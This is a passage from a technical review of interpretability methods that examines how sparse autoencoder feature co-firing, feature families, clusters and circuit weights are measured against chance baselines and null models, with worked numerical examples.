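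Changes in firing rates are another possible explanation. Phi only partly corrects for them, contrary to the paper's argument, because the highest phi a pair can reach depends on its firing rates. Better evidence against this explanation is that the two SAEs had similar distributions of firing rates, and that the jointly trained one had no dead features, compared with two in the baseline.

Finally, the new features might be narrower rather than cleaner. If the penalty separates blended concepts, one old feature should correlate with several new ones that have different meanings. The old feature for "let", for example, corresponds to separate new ones for invitations ("let's go"), changes of subject ("let me now turn to") and permission. Their correlations with the old feature are 0.692, 0.486 and 0.435, which is consistent with the three never firing together.

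The example of "too" is less convincing. The new features for "too hot" and "me too" have correlations of a = 0.710 and b = 0.799 with the old one. Two such correlations force the new features to have a phi with each other of at least

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] = 0.14

That is about equal to the largest value the paper reports for any pair within a dictionary. The two senses may be better separated than before, but the features still fire together far more often than expected by chance.

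The new features were also slightly easier for a language model to explain. Their average score was 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the old ones, and the new feature scored higher in 51.6% of matched pairs. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, the effects on phi were small and mixed.

About three quarters of the pairs in GPT-2 large had a negative phi, which the author attributes to sparsity. Only 64 features can fire on each token, but that limit alone would give two features with average firing rates a phi of about −0.00005, a tenth of the observed median of −0.0005. Topics seem a more likely explanation, since features confined to different topics rarely fire together.

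### Directions that depend on co-firing

A researcher might take similar decoder directions as independent support for a co-firing link. They are not independent, because training adjusts the directions of features that fire together. Costa and Tolooshams measure the interaction of two features as

interference = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, π is how often they fire together, and M is the average product of their activations when they do. Two similar directions don't interact at all if the features never fire together.

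Their main theorem covers a tied SAE with directions of length 1 and no added constants. When two features fire on the same token, a small training step pushes their directions towards a right angle. If both activations are 1 and the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.50, a step with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the similarity to about 0.49. Pairs that never fire together receive no direct push. The theorem assumes only these two features are active, but the pattern also appeared in SAEs with about 40 active features per token, trained on the small model Pythia-160M. During training, the overall similarity between directions rose while the measured interference fell from its peak.

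Most SAEs have separate encoders, and in those the result was nearly the opposite. Features that often fired together tended to have positively aligned decoder directions, while the encoder kept cross-talk between them low. Nearly perpendicular decoder directions are therefore weak evidence that two features in a constrained SAE are unrelated. In an ordinary SAE, similar directions are weak extra evidence that the features are related.

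Some training methods add such a push deliberately. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) penalise pairs of features that fire on the same input and have very similar directions. Together with other changes, this penalty reduced the number of near-duplicate features in one dictionary from 5,564 to 1. Near-duplicates tend to top lists of co-firing pairs, so the same analysis could produce very different lists for dictionaries trained with and without these changes.

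### Controls that start earlier

To detect these effects, a researcher has to randomise something before the firing table exists and repeat the analysis.

| Control | What changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Other training seeds | The SAE's random starting point | The result is peculiar to one training run |
| Permuted inputs | Which token each activation is compared with | The matches come only from how activations are distributed and how many candidates the search covers |
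| Untrained model | The model's weights | The text and the model's architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Random dictionary | The SAE's directions | Any large dictionary would give the result |
| Planted features | The whole model, replaced by known features | The SAE creates or hides such relations under the simulated conditions |

### Other seeds

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed can give very different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. If each feature had a 30% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, both members of a pair would reappear only 9% of the time.

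Features that fail to reappear aren't necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to return in another SAE. Unstable features contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but they reflected small sets of directions that did recur and that each SAE divided up differently. A group of co-firing features might therefore be reproducible even if none of its members are, so it makes sense to look for the group as well as the exact pairs.

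The novelty test in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* shows why the choice of control matters. An expander SAE saves memory by limiting each decoder direction to a few of the model's coordinates. A feature counted as new if its highest Jaccard score with any feature of an ordinary SAE was below 0.1. In the most restricted dictionary, which used seven of 512 coordinates per feature, 85% of features met this criterion.

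Two controls put that figure in context. The first replaced each feature's firings with random sets of the same size, and 97% of these looked new. A high share is expected, because two unrelated, equally common features reach a Jaccard score of 0.1 only if each fires on about 18% of tokens. The second control compared two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds, and 68% of features looked new. The restricted dictionary therefore overlapped the ordinary one more than random sets would, but its share of new features was 17 percentage points higher than seed variation alone produced. With 50 coordinates per feature, the share was also 68%, so seed variation could account for all of it.

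The paper's main text gives 81% instead of 85% and says this is well above the random baseline, but the 97% in its appendix shows that it is below. The seed comparison is the more useful of the two controls because nobody would expect a trained dictionary to fire at random.

Agreement between seeds can't show that a relation is real, because every run may have the same bias. For example, absorption may well appear in every run if it lowers the training penalty. In simulated data, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features (r = 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations), but they caution that agreement doesn't establish recovery.

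### Permuted inputs and untrained models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in different models. They ran two language models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and matched neurons across the models if each was the other's most correlated counterpart. They then randomly permuted the token positions for one model and repeated the search. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but these no longer lined up with the other model's. The number of matches fell to roughly 20 to 100 and no longer grew steadily with model size.

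This control repeats the whole search, so it accounts for the advantage of picking the best match among many thousands of neurons. But like any shuffle across the whole text, it also removes matches that reflect only a shared topic, so permuting positions within documents would be a stricter test. For two features of one dictionary, permuting one feature's activations is another shuffle of the firing table, so it can't detect absorption.

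Dravid and colleagues also repeated the search on untrained networks and found few matches. Results for SAEs are less reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs from trained models.

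An untrained model still receives real text, and its activations differ from word to word. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the interpretable features of such models tend to be simple ones, such as those that fire on a single token. In its own comparison, the paper found only small similarities between SAE features from randomised and original models.

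Two features that both respond to the word "bank" might fire together even in a model that had learned nothing. A researcher could compare how many pairs exceed a given lift in a trained model and in an untrained one. Comparing individual pairs would be harder, because most of the trained model's features may have no counterpart in the untrained model.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but restricted the SAE. One version had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had random encoder directions, and learned only its decoder and the thresholds for firing. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

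| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy column shows how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others. Language models predicted when a feature would fire about as accurately from descriptions of soft-frozen features (0.88) as from descriptions of fully trained ones (0.90).

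Korznikov and colleagues write in their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on accuracy in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. The soft-frozen version, which came closest overall, is also far from purely random, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new directions. Still, because the gaps are small, high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

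The frozen encoder is the most useful version for studying co-firing, because training can't change the directions that make its features fire. If it produced as many strong pairs and clusters as a trained SAE, the clusters would reflect the overall shape of the model's activations rather than anything the dictionary had learned. The frozen-decoder versions are a weaker control because their encoders can still learn when each feature should fire.

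### Planted features

The correct firing table is known for simulated data but not for a language model. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

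The planted features fired independently, so any excess overlap between the learned features, beyond sampling error, must come from the SAE. One could therefore use the same data to measure false co-firing. But independent features can't show how often an SAE hides a real relation, and the high failure rate may not carry over to language models. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, yet it had no clear advantage over the random baselines on real activations.

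Choi and colleagues found that recovery also depends heavily on the number of features. With 768 dimensions, equally common features and 60 active at a time, TopK's learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were about 3,000 features, but only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. The correlation between learned and true activations fell from 0.86 to 0.02, so a firing table from the larger dictionary would be almost unrelated to the true one. Nobody knows which of these conditions is closer to a real model.

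*SynthSAEBench* also plants correlations and hierarchies, so it can be used to test whether an SAE hides relations between features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 features on data from the benchmark's 16,384 planted features, and hedging occurs under these conditions. It matches each learned feature to its most correlated true feature, then uses F1, which equals the Dice coefficient, to score how well their firings agree.

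A high F1 doesn't guarantee correct co-firing. The absorbed "animal" feature fires on 40,000 of the 50,000 correct tokens and nowhere else, which gives an F1 of 0.89, but its lift with "dog" falls from 20 to 0 because it misses every token the two features should share. If it had missed 10,000 tokens at random instead, F1 would be the same and the lift would still be about 20. A benchmark for co-firing should therefore calculate the lift of each planted pair in both the true and learned tables, and count the relations the SAE loses or adds.

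## Feature families under different baselines

Real models have no planted relations to check against, so the evidence for a feature family depends on the baseline researchers compare its co-firing with. The studies that have grouped features by co-firing used very different baselines, and some did not correct for how often each feature fired.

### Families of research topics

The term "feature family" comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who studied scientific abstracts instead of running text. They used a commercial embedding model to turn each abstract into a single list of numbers, then trained SAEs on these lists. One set of SAEs covered 272,000 astrophysics papers and another covered 153,000 machine learning papers. A feature in these SAEs fires on a whole abstract, so two features co-fire if both fire on the same abstract.

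They built the families as follows:

1. Keep only the features that a language model could describe well enough to predict where they fire.
2. For each pair, divide the number of shared abstracts by the number on which one of the two features fires.
3. Drop every link with a value below 0.1.
4. Connect the features with a maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the largest total weight that contains no loops.
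5. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, and follow the links down from each feature that has no parent.
6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, discarding families that largely duplicate others.

Step 2 uses a one-way conditional probability, which corrects for the frequency of one feature in the pair but not the other. The threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a different lift depending on how often the other feature fires. In the smallest SAE, 16 of 3,072 features are active on each abstract, so the average feature fires on 0.52% of abstracts. A conditional probability of 0.1 is a lift of 19 if the other feature fires at that average rate, but a lift of 1, as expected for unrelated features, if it fires on 10% of abstracts.

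The later steps can make this look like a hierarchy. Take a dictionary of unrelated features in which the most common one fires on 15% of abstracts and the next most common on 8%. Apart from chance overlaps among rare features, each remaining feature shares about 15% of its firings with the most common one and a smaller percentage with any other. If the tree uses the larger of each pair's two values, it will link every feature to the most common one, and all these links will pass the threshold. The result is a large family with a broad parent and many narrow children that seldom fire together, which is how O'Neill and colleagues describe a real family.

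Two ratios are reported as evidence that the feature families are real. The first compares how often a parent feature fires with its children to how often the children fire with each other. The second compares how often features in the same family fire together to how often features from different families do.

| Papers | Features in the SAE | Parent–child / child–child | Within / between families | Share of features in a clean family |
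|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 6.87 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 3.5 | 7.33 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 41% |

For unrelated features, the first ratio equals the parent's firing count divided by that of a typical child. A ratio of 11 would therefore arise by chance if parents fired 11 times as often as their children, and step 5 ensures that parents fire more often. The second ratio has a different weakness, because O'Neill and colleagues selected the families using the same co-firing counts. Co-firing within families would probably be higher even in a shuffled table.

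None of this shows that the families are accidental. A fair test would shuffle each feature's firings among the abstracts, run all six steps on the shuffled table, and compare the ratios. Every abstract activates the same number of features, so a shuffle that preserves only each feature's firing count would be nearly right. The shuffle shouldn't hold the subject of the abstracts fixed, because a family of features about exoplanets is meant to reflect subject matter.

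### Lobes in Gemma

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for much larger groups, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the language model Gemma-2-2B and recorded which features fired in an SAE on layer 12. The SAE had about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active on each token. A feature counted as firing only if its activation was above 1, and two features co-fired if both fired in the same 256-token block. They used at most four blocks from each document.

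They scored every pair of features with five coefficients: Jaccard, Dice, overlap, phi and simple matching, which is the share of blocks on which both features fire or neither does. A standard clustering program then divided the features into a chosen number of lobes. With phi and two lobes, one lobe was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third lobe mainly split the English lobe into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

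Li and colleagues wanted to know whether features in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions. They tested this in two ways:

- They clustered the features a second time, using only the directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. For the null model, they randomly permuted the labels of the direction-based clusters.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. For the null model, they replaced the directions with random ones.

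The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from these null models. Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

That conclusion holds for the match between lobes and directions. But both null models randomize only the directions or the direction-based labels, leaving the firing table and the lobes unchanged. The tests therefore show that features which co-fire also lie near each other in space, but not whether they co-fire more than their frequencies and topics would produce.

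The 954 standard deviations also measure how strong the evidence for agreement is, not how closely the two groupings agree. With 16,384 features, the agreement between two random groupings hardly varies, so even a modest real agreement lies far outside the null distribution. If both methods divided the features into two equal halves, they would reach 954 standard deviations by agreeing on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. Random directions are an especially easy baseline to beat, because training adjusts the directions of features that fire together.

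Of the five scores, only phi is zero for unrelated features whatever their firing rates, and the lobes based on phi matched the directions best. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five scores, so it is unlikely to be a by-product of firing rates.

Topic alone can produce apparent feature families. Suppose half of all blocks are code and half are English, and each feature fires in 20% of the blocks of its own kind and never in the other kind. If the features are otherwise independent, two code features fire together in 2% of all blocks, compared with the 1% expected from their overall firing rates, so phi is 0.11. A code feature and an English feature never fire together, which gives a phi of −0.11. A clustering program would find two clear lobes, even though the features in each lobe share only the kind of text they fire in.

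The lobes that Li and colleagues found may be similar, since they match document types so well. Shuffling firings only between documents of the same type would probably remove most of the structure. That result would rule out reading a lobe as a set of features that work together in some closer way than firing on the same type of document. It would not refute their main claim, because it would still be interesting that a model's code features are in one region.

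Another test would be to compare neighbouring blocks, as in Wang and colleagues' design. This needs no document labels. If co-firing between neighbouring blocks gave the same lobes, the lobes would reflect whole documents rather than anything more local.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues come closer to a baseline for co-firing itself. They compared phi between each feature and its nearest neighbours by direction with phi between each feature and a randomly drawn partner. Phi was higher for the neighbours, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0. But a random partner usually differs in firing rate and topic, so this comparison leaves the same question open.

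### Clusters in small and large dictionaries

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted co-firing on single tokens, which removes much of the overlap that comes from sharing a document. They used SAEs for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 49,152 features, along with several for Gemma-2-2B. To reduce noise in GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5.

They scored pairs of features with the Jaccard index instead of the raw count because a few features fired on very many tokens. The index keeps a very common feature from linking to everything, since tokens where it fires without the other feature lower the score. They then removed weak links, adjusting the threshold until the largest connected group had no more than 200 features. The remaining groups were their clusters.

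In Gemma, this procedure at first gave a misleadingly high threshold because many features fired on the special token that marks the start of a text, which made them all appear strongly related. Clarke and colleagues fixed this by excluding special tokens. A null model that preserved token totals would also have partly corrected for it.

The full study compared co-firing with chance for all pairs together, but not for the clusters. The expected rate was the product of the two features' firing rates. In an earlier talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) reported that features "co-occur more than chance" even in large SAEs. The full results are more mixed, with many pairs firing together much less often than expected and others more often.

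Differences in topic could produce both departures, but variation in token totals could explain only the excesses. Shuffling within documents or topics would show how much of the spread remains.

Clarke and colleagues also found that co-firing declines as dictionaries grow. Part of this decline follows from lower firing rates. The number of active features levelled off at about 30 per token in the larger GPT-2 dictionaries, so in a dictionary four times as large, the average feature fires a quarter as often and the expected overlap of an average pair falls to a sixteenth. In a sample of 2.048 million tokens, the expected overlap falls from 12 tokens at 12,288 features to 0.76 at 49,152. More relevant here, pairs that exceeded the expected rate also became less common.

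The clusters also became smaller, and the percentage of features belonging to one fell before levelling off. The rule for choosing the threshold may be part of the reason, because it limits the largest cluster to 200 features, which is 26% of a dictionary of 768 but only 0.4% of a dictionary of 49,152. However, using one Jaccard threshold for all dictionary sizes would ignore the change in firing rates. The comparison would be fairer if each dictionary's firings were shuffled and its threshold set so that the same small number of shuffled pairs exceeded it.

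Many clusters would easily survive a correction for frequency. One cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has a feature for each day of the week and a hub feature linked to the other seven. Unrelated rare features have Jaccard scores close to zero, so almost any visible link between rare features is far above chance.

A stricter null model could still remove the hub's links. The model has separate tokens for "Friday" with and without a space before it. The hub fires on day names without the space, together with the feature for the day named. If both features fire every time such a token occurs, a shuffle that moves firings only between occurrences of the same token would reduce their lift to 1. But on its own, the hub looks like a second feature for Tuesday, and Clarke and colleagues could identify its role only by examining the cluster.

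### A parent that fires on nearly everything

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, used the same kind of score as O'Neill and colleagues but a stricter threshold. They trained six types of SAE, most with 6,144 features, on the outputs of image models. They made feature A the parent of feature B if A was active on at least 90% of B's firings, giving more weight to images on which B fired strongly. The method comes from *CFM* (2026), which used a threshold of 0.75, chosen by inspection as the lowest value that avoided spurious children in the hierarchies.

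A 90% threshold is less strict when the parent fires often. A parent that fires on 95% of images is active on about 95% of the firings of any unrelated feature, so nearly every feature in the dictionary qualifies as its child. If the parent is active on exactly 90% of a feature's firings, that feature still qualifies, even though the parent fires slightly less often on those images than on other images.

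The table shows how this changes with the parent's firing rate. H is Loevinger's coefficient, which is (share − parent's firing rate) / (1 − parent's firing rate) when the parent fires more often than the child. The last column gives the chance that an unrelated feature with 20 firings passes the threshold, ignoring the extra weight for strong activations.

| Parent fires on | Lift at a share of 90% | H at a share of 90% | Unrelated features that pass |
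|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of images | 90 | 0.90 | almost none |
| 10% | 9 | 0.89 | almost none |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.50 | 21% |
| 95% | 0.95 | −1 | 92% |

The threshold of 0.9 works well without correction for parents that fire on up to half of the images. It fails only for extremely common parents, and Grandien and colleagues added two rules that help. They dropped features that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because conditional probabilities for these features are unreliable. They also removed any parent whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary (about 307 features), reasoning that such parents are often active everywhere and have no clear meaning.

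The second rule would catch the parent that fires on 95% of images but might miss one that fires on 80%. If the dictionary contained 1,000 unrelated features with 20 firings each, about 206 would become children of the 80% parent by chance, which is below the limit. Requiring 100 firings instead of 20 would reduce the proportion that pass from 21% to about 0.6%. Requiring a minimum H would address the problem more directly, because H is zero on average for unrelated features no matter how often the parent fires.

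With these rules, the graph for an ordinary SAE trained on outputs of the image model CLIP contained about 2,100 features in 225 groups, each consisting of a parent and its children. Removing the limit on children made this graph larger but worse, which suggests that many of the parents the limit excludes are poor ones. Changing the 0.9 threshold altered the size of the graphs but largely preserved the ranking of the SAE types.

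Grandien and colleagues then checked the hierarchies with measures not based on co-firing. They tested whether the images that activate a child resemble each other more than the images that activate its parent, and whether children of the same parent are similar. Both measures had a random reference value, and the ordinary SAE did well on both. This is better evidence of meaningful families than the 90% share, which the method guarantees when it builds the graph.

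They also measure how often an active parent has at least one active child. This measure needs a reference value too, but has none. The ordinary SAE's groups averaged about 13 children. If each child fired independently at the dictionary's average rate of about 1%, at least one would be active on about 13% of images by chance. Larger groups would score higher even if their features were no more closely related.

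Some families also formed for reasons that correcting for frequency would not address. In one, the parent fired mainly on birds in flight against an open sky, and its children included features for birds, plants and the moon. Grandien and colleagues attribute this family to spurious co-occurrence. Such features might fire together because their images share a background, and a null model would have to compare images with similar backgrounds to detect that. Other families were surprising but sensible. One grouped swimming pools with billiards, apparently because CLIP was trained on captions that use the word "pool" for both.

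### The null model inside modularity

Many programs that search networks for communities, meaning groups of closely connected nodes, try to maximise a score called modularity. This score has its own null model. If w_ij is the weight of the link between features i and j, s_i is the total weight of i's links and W is the total weight of all links in the network, modularity is

Q = (1 / 2W) × Σ [ w_ij − s_i × s_j / (2W) ]

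where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of features in the same community. The term s_i × s_j / (2W) is the expected weight of a link if each feature kept its total but the links joined features at random. It has the same form as the expected overlap n_A × n_B / N, with link weights in place of firings.

This null model reduces the influence of features that link to everything. Suppose 2W is 20,000, an ordinary feature's links add up to 10, and a very broad feature's links add up to 1,000. The expected weight is 0.005 for a link between two ordinary features and 0.5 for a link between an ordinary feature and the broad one. If both links have a weight of 1, the first adds almost twice as much to a community's modularity.

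Modularity can't detect whether the links themselves arose by chance, which is a problem if a researcher builds them from uncorrected scores. Suppose 200 rare features form 100 separate pairs, each joined by one accidental link of equal weight. If every pair is its own community, each contains 1/100 of the links, compared with (1/100)² expected under the null model. The modularity is then 100 × (1/100 − 1/10,000) = 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. To test whether the communities are stronger than expected by chance, a researcher would have to shuffle the firings, rebuild the network and repeat the search for communities.

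*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* built networks of features across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small from four scores, including the Jaccard index and both one-way conditional probabilities, and used modularity to find communities in them. In one community, an early feature fires on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a feature two layers later fires mainly on evidence in court. In the paper's examples, features from the same layer had decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, although the search did not use those directions.

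The standard null model fits this network poorly. The researchers linked features only between neighbouring layers, but modularity's null model allows random links between any two features, including two in the same layer. If the links between each pair of neighbouring layers had the same total weight, the average expected weight under this model for features in the middle layers would be less than a fifth of what random links between neighbouring layers would produce. Ordinary links could therefore look stronger than expected. The paper suggests that methods designed to find communities in layered networks might give more meaningful results.

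### Useful families that are not surprising

Uncorrected scores can reasonably be defended, because researchers often want a family in order to label many features at once or change them together, and neither purpose requires the features to fire together more than chance would predict. For example, the days-of-the-week cluster clarified what its hub does, even though shared tokens might account for all the hub's links. Someone who plans to change one feature may also want to know which others are usually active at the same time, which the raw percentage shows and lift does not.

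O'Neill and colleagues tested both uses. To test labels, they asked GPT-4o to write a single description of a whole family, then use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The typical F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the SAE. If half of the test abstracts activated the family, always predicting "yes" would score 0.67, so 0.73 is a modest result, though 0.86 is more convincing.

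O'Neill and colleagues tested steering on 50 real search queries in each field. They turned one feature of a query up and another down, retrieved the ten closest papers, and asked a language model to identify from five options what had changed. Changing single features worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, with about 20% higher accuracy at a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original query. Changing whole families was about as accurate as changing single features, but it outperformed rewriting only when the family was turned down. The researchers suggest that turning down a family suppresses a concept thoroughly, while strengthening a general concept may not require all of its narrow versions.

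These results support the usefulness of families more directly than a p-value could. They don't establish that how the families were found matters, because the comparison was with single features and rewritten queries. A better control would be families of the same size built from shuffled firings, with parents and children that fire as often as the originals. If those were equally easy to label and steer, the original co-firing links would have contributed little.

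Very common parents remain a problem even when the goal is usefulness. Knowing that a child is active gives almost no information about a parent that is active on 95% of images, and adding that parent to every family would make the families harder to tell apart. Correcting for frequency here has a practical purpose unrelated to statistical significance.

A family chosen for its usefulness can also have gaps. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in Gemma-2-2B for the number words from "two" to "ten" that lacked the feature for "one". That feature's direction was closer than any other feature's to the direction a separately trained classifier used to detect number words, but it fired too rarely with the others to join the cluster. The researchers suspect this is related to absorption. Using this cluster to suppress number words would leave "one" untouched, and no change of baseline would have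 added the missing feature.

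## Circuits and the connections between features

Calling a group of features a circuit is a stronger claim than calling it a family, because it means that one feature's output changes what another feature does. Researchers can read part of that influence from the weights, without running any text. But many of the connections in the weights seem to do nothing, so researchers have used co-firing to separate these from the rest, which again requires a baseline for how often features would fire together by chance.

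### Virtual weights and interference

When a transcoder feature fires, it adds its decoder direction to the residual stream. Later features read the stream through their encoder directions. For a source feature i and a later target feature j, the virtual weight is

V_ij = (decoder direction of i) · (encoder direction of j)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. In a cross-layer transcoder, which has a separate decoder direction for each later layer, the weight uses the sum of the directions that enter the stream before the target reads it. If the source has an activation of 2 and the virtual weight is 0.3, the source adds 0.6 to the target's input, and the target fires if its total input passes a threshold. The virtual weight leaves out any influence that travels through attention, which moves information between tokens, or through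 other features along the way.

Almost no virtual weight is exactly zero, because features far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. Two random unit vectors in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.06, positive or negative. With 4,096 random sources, the largest weight into a given target would be about 0.23 by chance.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products interference weights. They trained a tiny network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then measured how removing each weight changed the error. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the error, and as interference otherwise. When they trained a second network from another random seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

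Another of their networks had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is likely because these weights do not harm the network's performance. If the target should be silent whenever the source is active, a large negative input only pushes it further below its threshold. The note is informal and describes its results as preliminary.

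Large models show something similar. Ameisen and colleagues found large virtual weights between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that never fired together in millions of tokens, though this is also expected by chance when both features are rare.

One remedy is to study only features that are active on a narrow task. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that fired on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. This works like a null model that holds the topic fixed, but it requires a task with few enough possible inputs to list. For the whole dictionary, they used co-firing instead.

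### Two corrections

The first correction is the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed. It multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target fires:

ERA = E[1(a_j > 0) × a_i] × V_ij

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of source and target, E is the average over all tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when the target fires and 0 otherwise. Because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, Ameisen and colleagues also proposed a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

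TWERA = (E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j]) × V_ij

To see what this corrects for, define an activation-weighted lift:

L_ij = E[a_i × a_j] / (E[a_i] × E[a_j])

This is ordinary lift when every activation is 0 or 1, and it equals 1 when the two activations are independent. Multiplying both sides by E[a_i] gives E[a_i] × L_ij = E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j], which is the multiplier in TWERA. Therefore

TWERA = V_ij × E[a_i] × L_ij

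The target's average activation cancels out but the source's remains, so TWERA corrects for how common the target is but not for how common the source is. ERA corrects for neither. When activations are 0 or 1, the TWERA multiplier is the share of the target's firings on which the source also fires. This is the same one-way percentage that gave very common parents too many children in the feature hierarchies.

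Suppose two sources have equal virtual weights to the same target:

| | Unrelated source | Related source |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average activation | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Activation-weighted lift | 1 | 40 |
| TWERA | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The unrelated source scores 12.5 times as high as the related one, which would need a lift of 500 to match it. Even with a virtual weight of only 0.01, the unrelated source would score 0.005 and still rank first. This arithmetic explains the tiny weights with strong scores that Ameisen and colleagues noticed.

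### Contribution or surprise

A good argument for leaving the source's frequency in is that a global weight is supposed to describe how the model computes. In the example, the unrelated source adds 0.05 to the target's input on an average token where the target fires, while the related source adds 0.004. Dividing by the source's average activation would rank connections by how surprising they are to a researcher, which has no bearing on the model's computation.

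The defence is convincing if the question is what the target's input consists of. It is weaker if the question is what makes the target fire on some tokens and not on others. A source with an activation of 0.5 on every token adds the same 0.05 everywhere, which has the same effect as lowering the target's threshold by 0.05. A researcher interested in the second question could subtract the contribution expected by chance:

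V_ij × (E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j] − E[a_i]) = V_ij × E[a_i] × (L_ij − 1)

The unrelated source then scores 0 and the related one 0.0039. Unlike lift, this score is in units of input to the target, so a source doesn't rank at the top just because it is rare. The score would still need testing, and like TWERA it doesn't show whether a shared topic produced the overlap.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that TWERA often differs greatly from the raw weights, which makes it sensitive to the dataset. Suppose the target fires equally often and equally strongly in code and in prose, while the source has an average activation of 0.5 in code and 0 in prose. If the two are independent within each kind of text, the same model has a TWERA multiplier of 0.05 in a collection that is 10% code and 0.25 in one that is 50% code. If the target fired only in code, the multiplier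 would be 0.5 in both collections, so the problem is worst for targets that fire in several kinds of text.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues start from the weights alone. They keep connections from earlier features if the weights lie more than three standard deviations from the average, use these connections to guess which tokens should activate the target feature, and then run those tokens through the model to check whether the target activates. The last step is essential because, among 16,384 normally distributed weights, about 44 would lie beyond three standard deviations by chance. The method suits only features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context.

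Neither ERA nor TWERA handles inhibition well. If other features add 3 to the target's input and the source subtracts 5, the total is −2 and the target does not fire. Both corrections count only tokens on which the target fires, so a source that always silences the target scores zero, the same as an interference weight between features that never fire together.

### Weights that help and weights that hurt

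To find out which weights matter, one can remove them and measure how the model's predictions change. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* for a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They described the model in terms of tokens, positions in the text, 4,096 transcoder features and possible next tokens, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

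They scored each weight on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how far a weight shifts the model's predicted probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is how much the model's average error, or loss, rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. A weight needs some effectiveness to be helpful or harmful, but effectiveness doesn't determine which.

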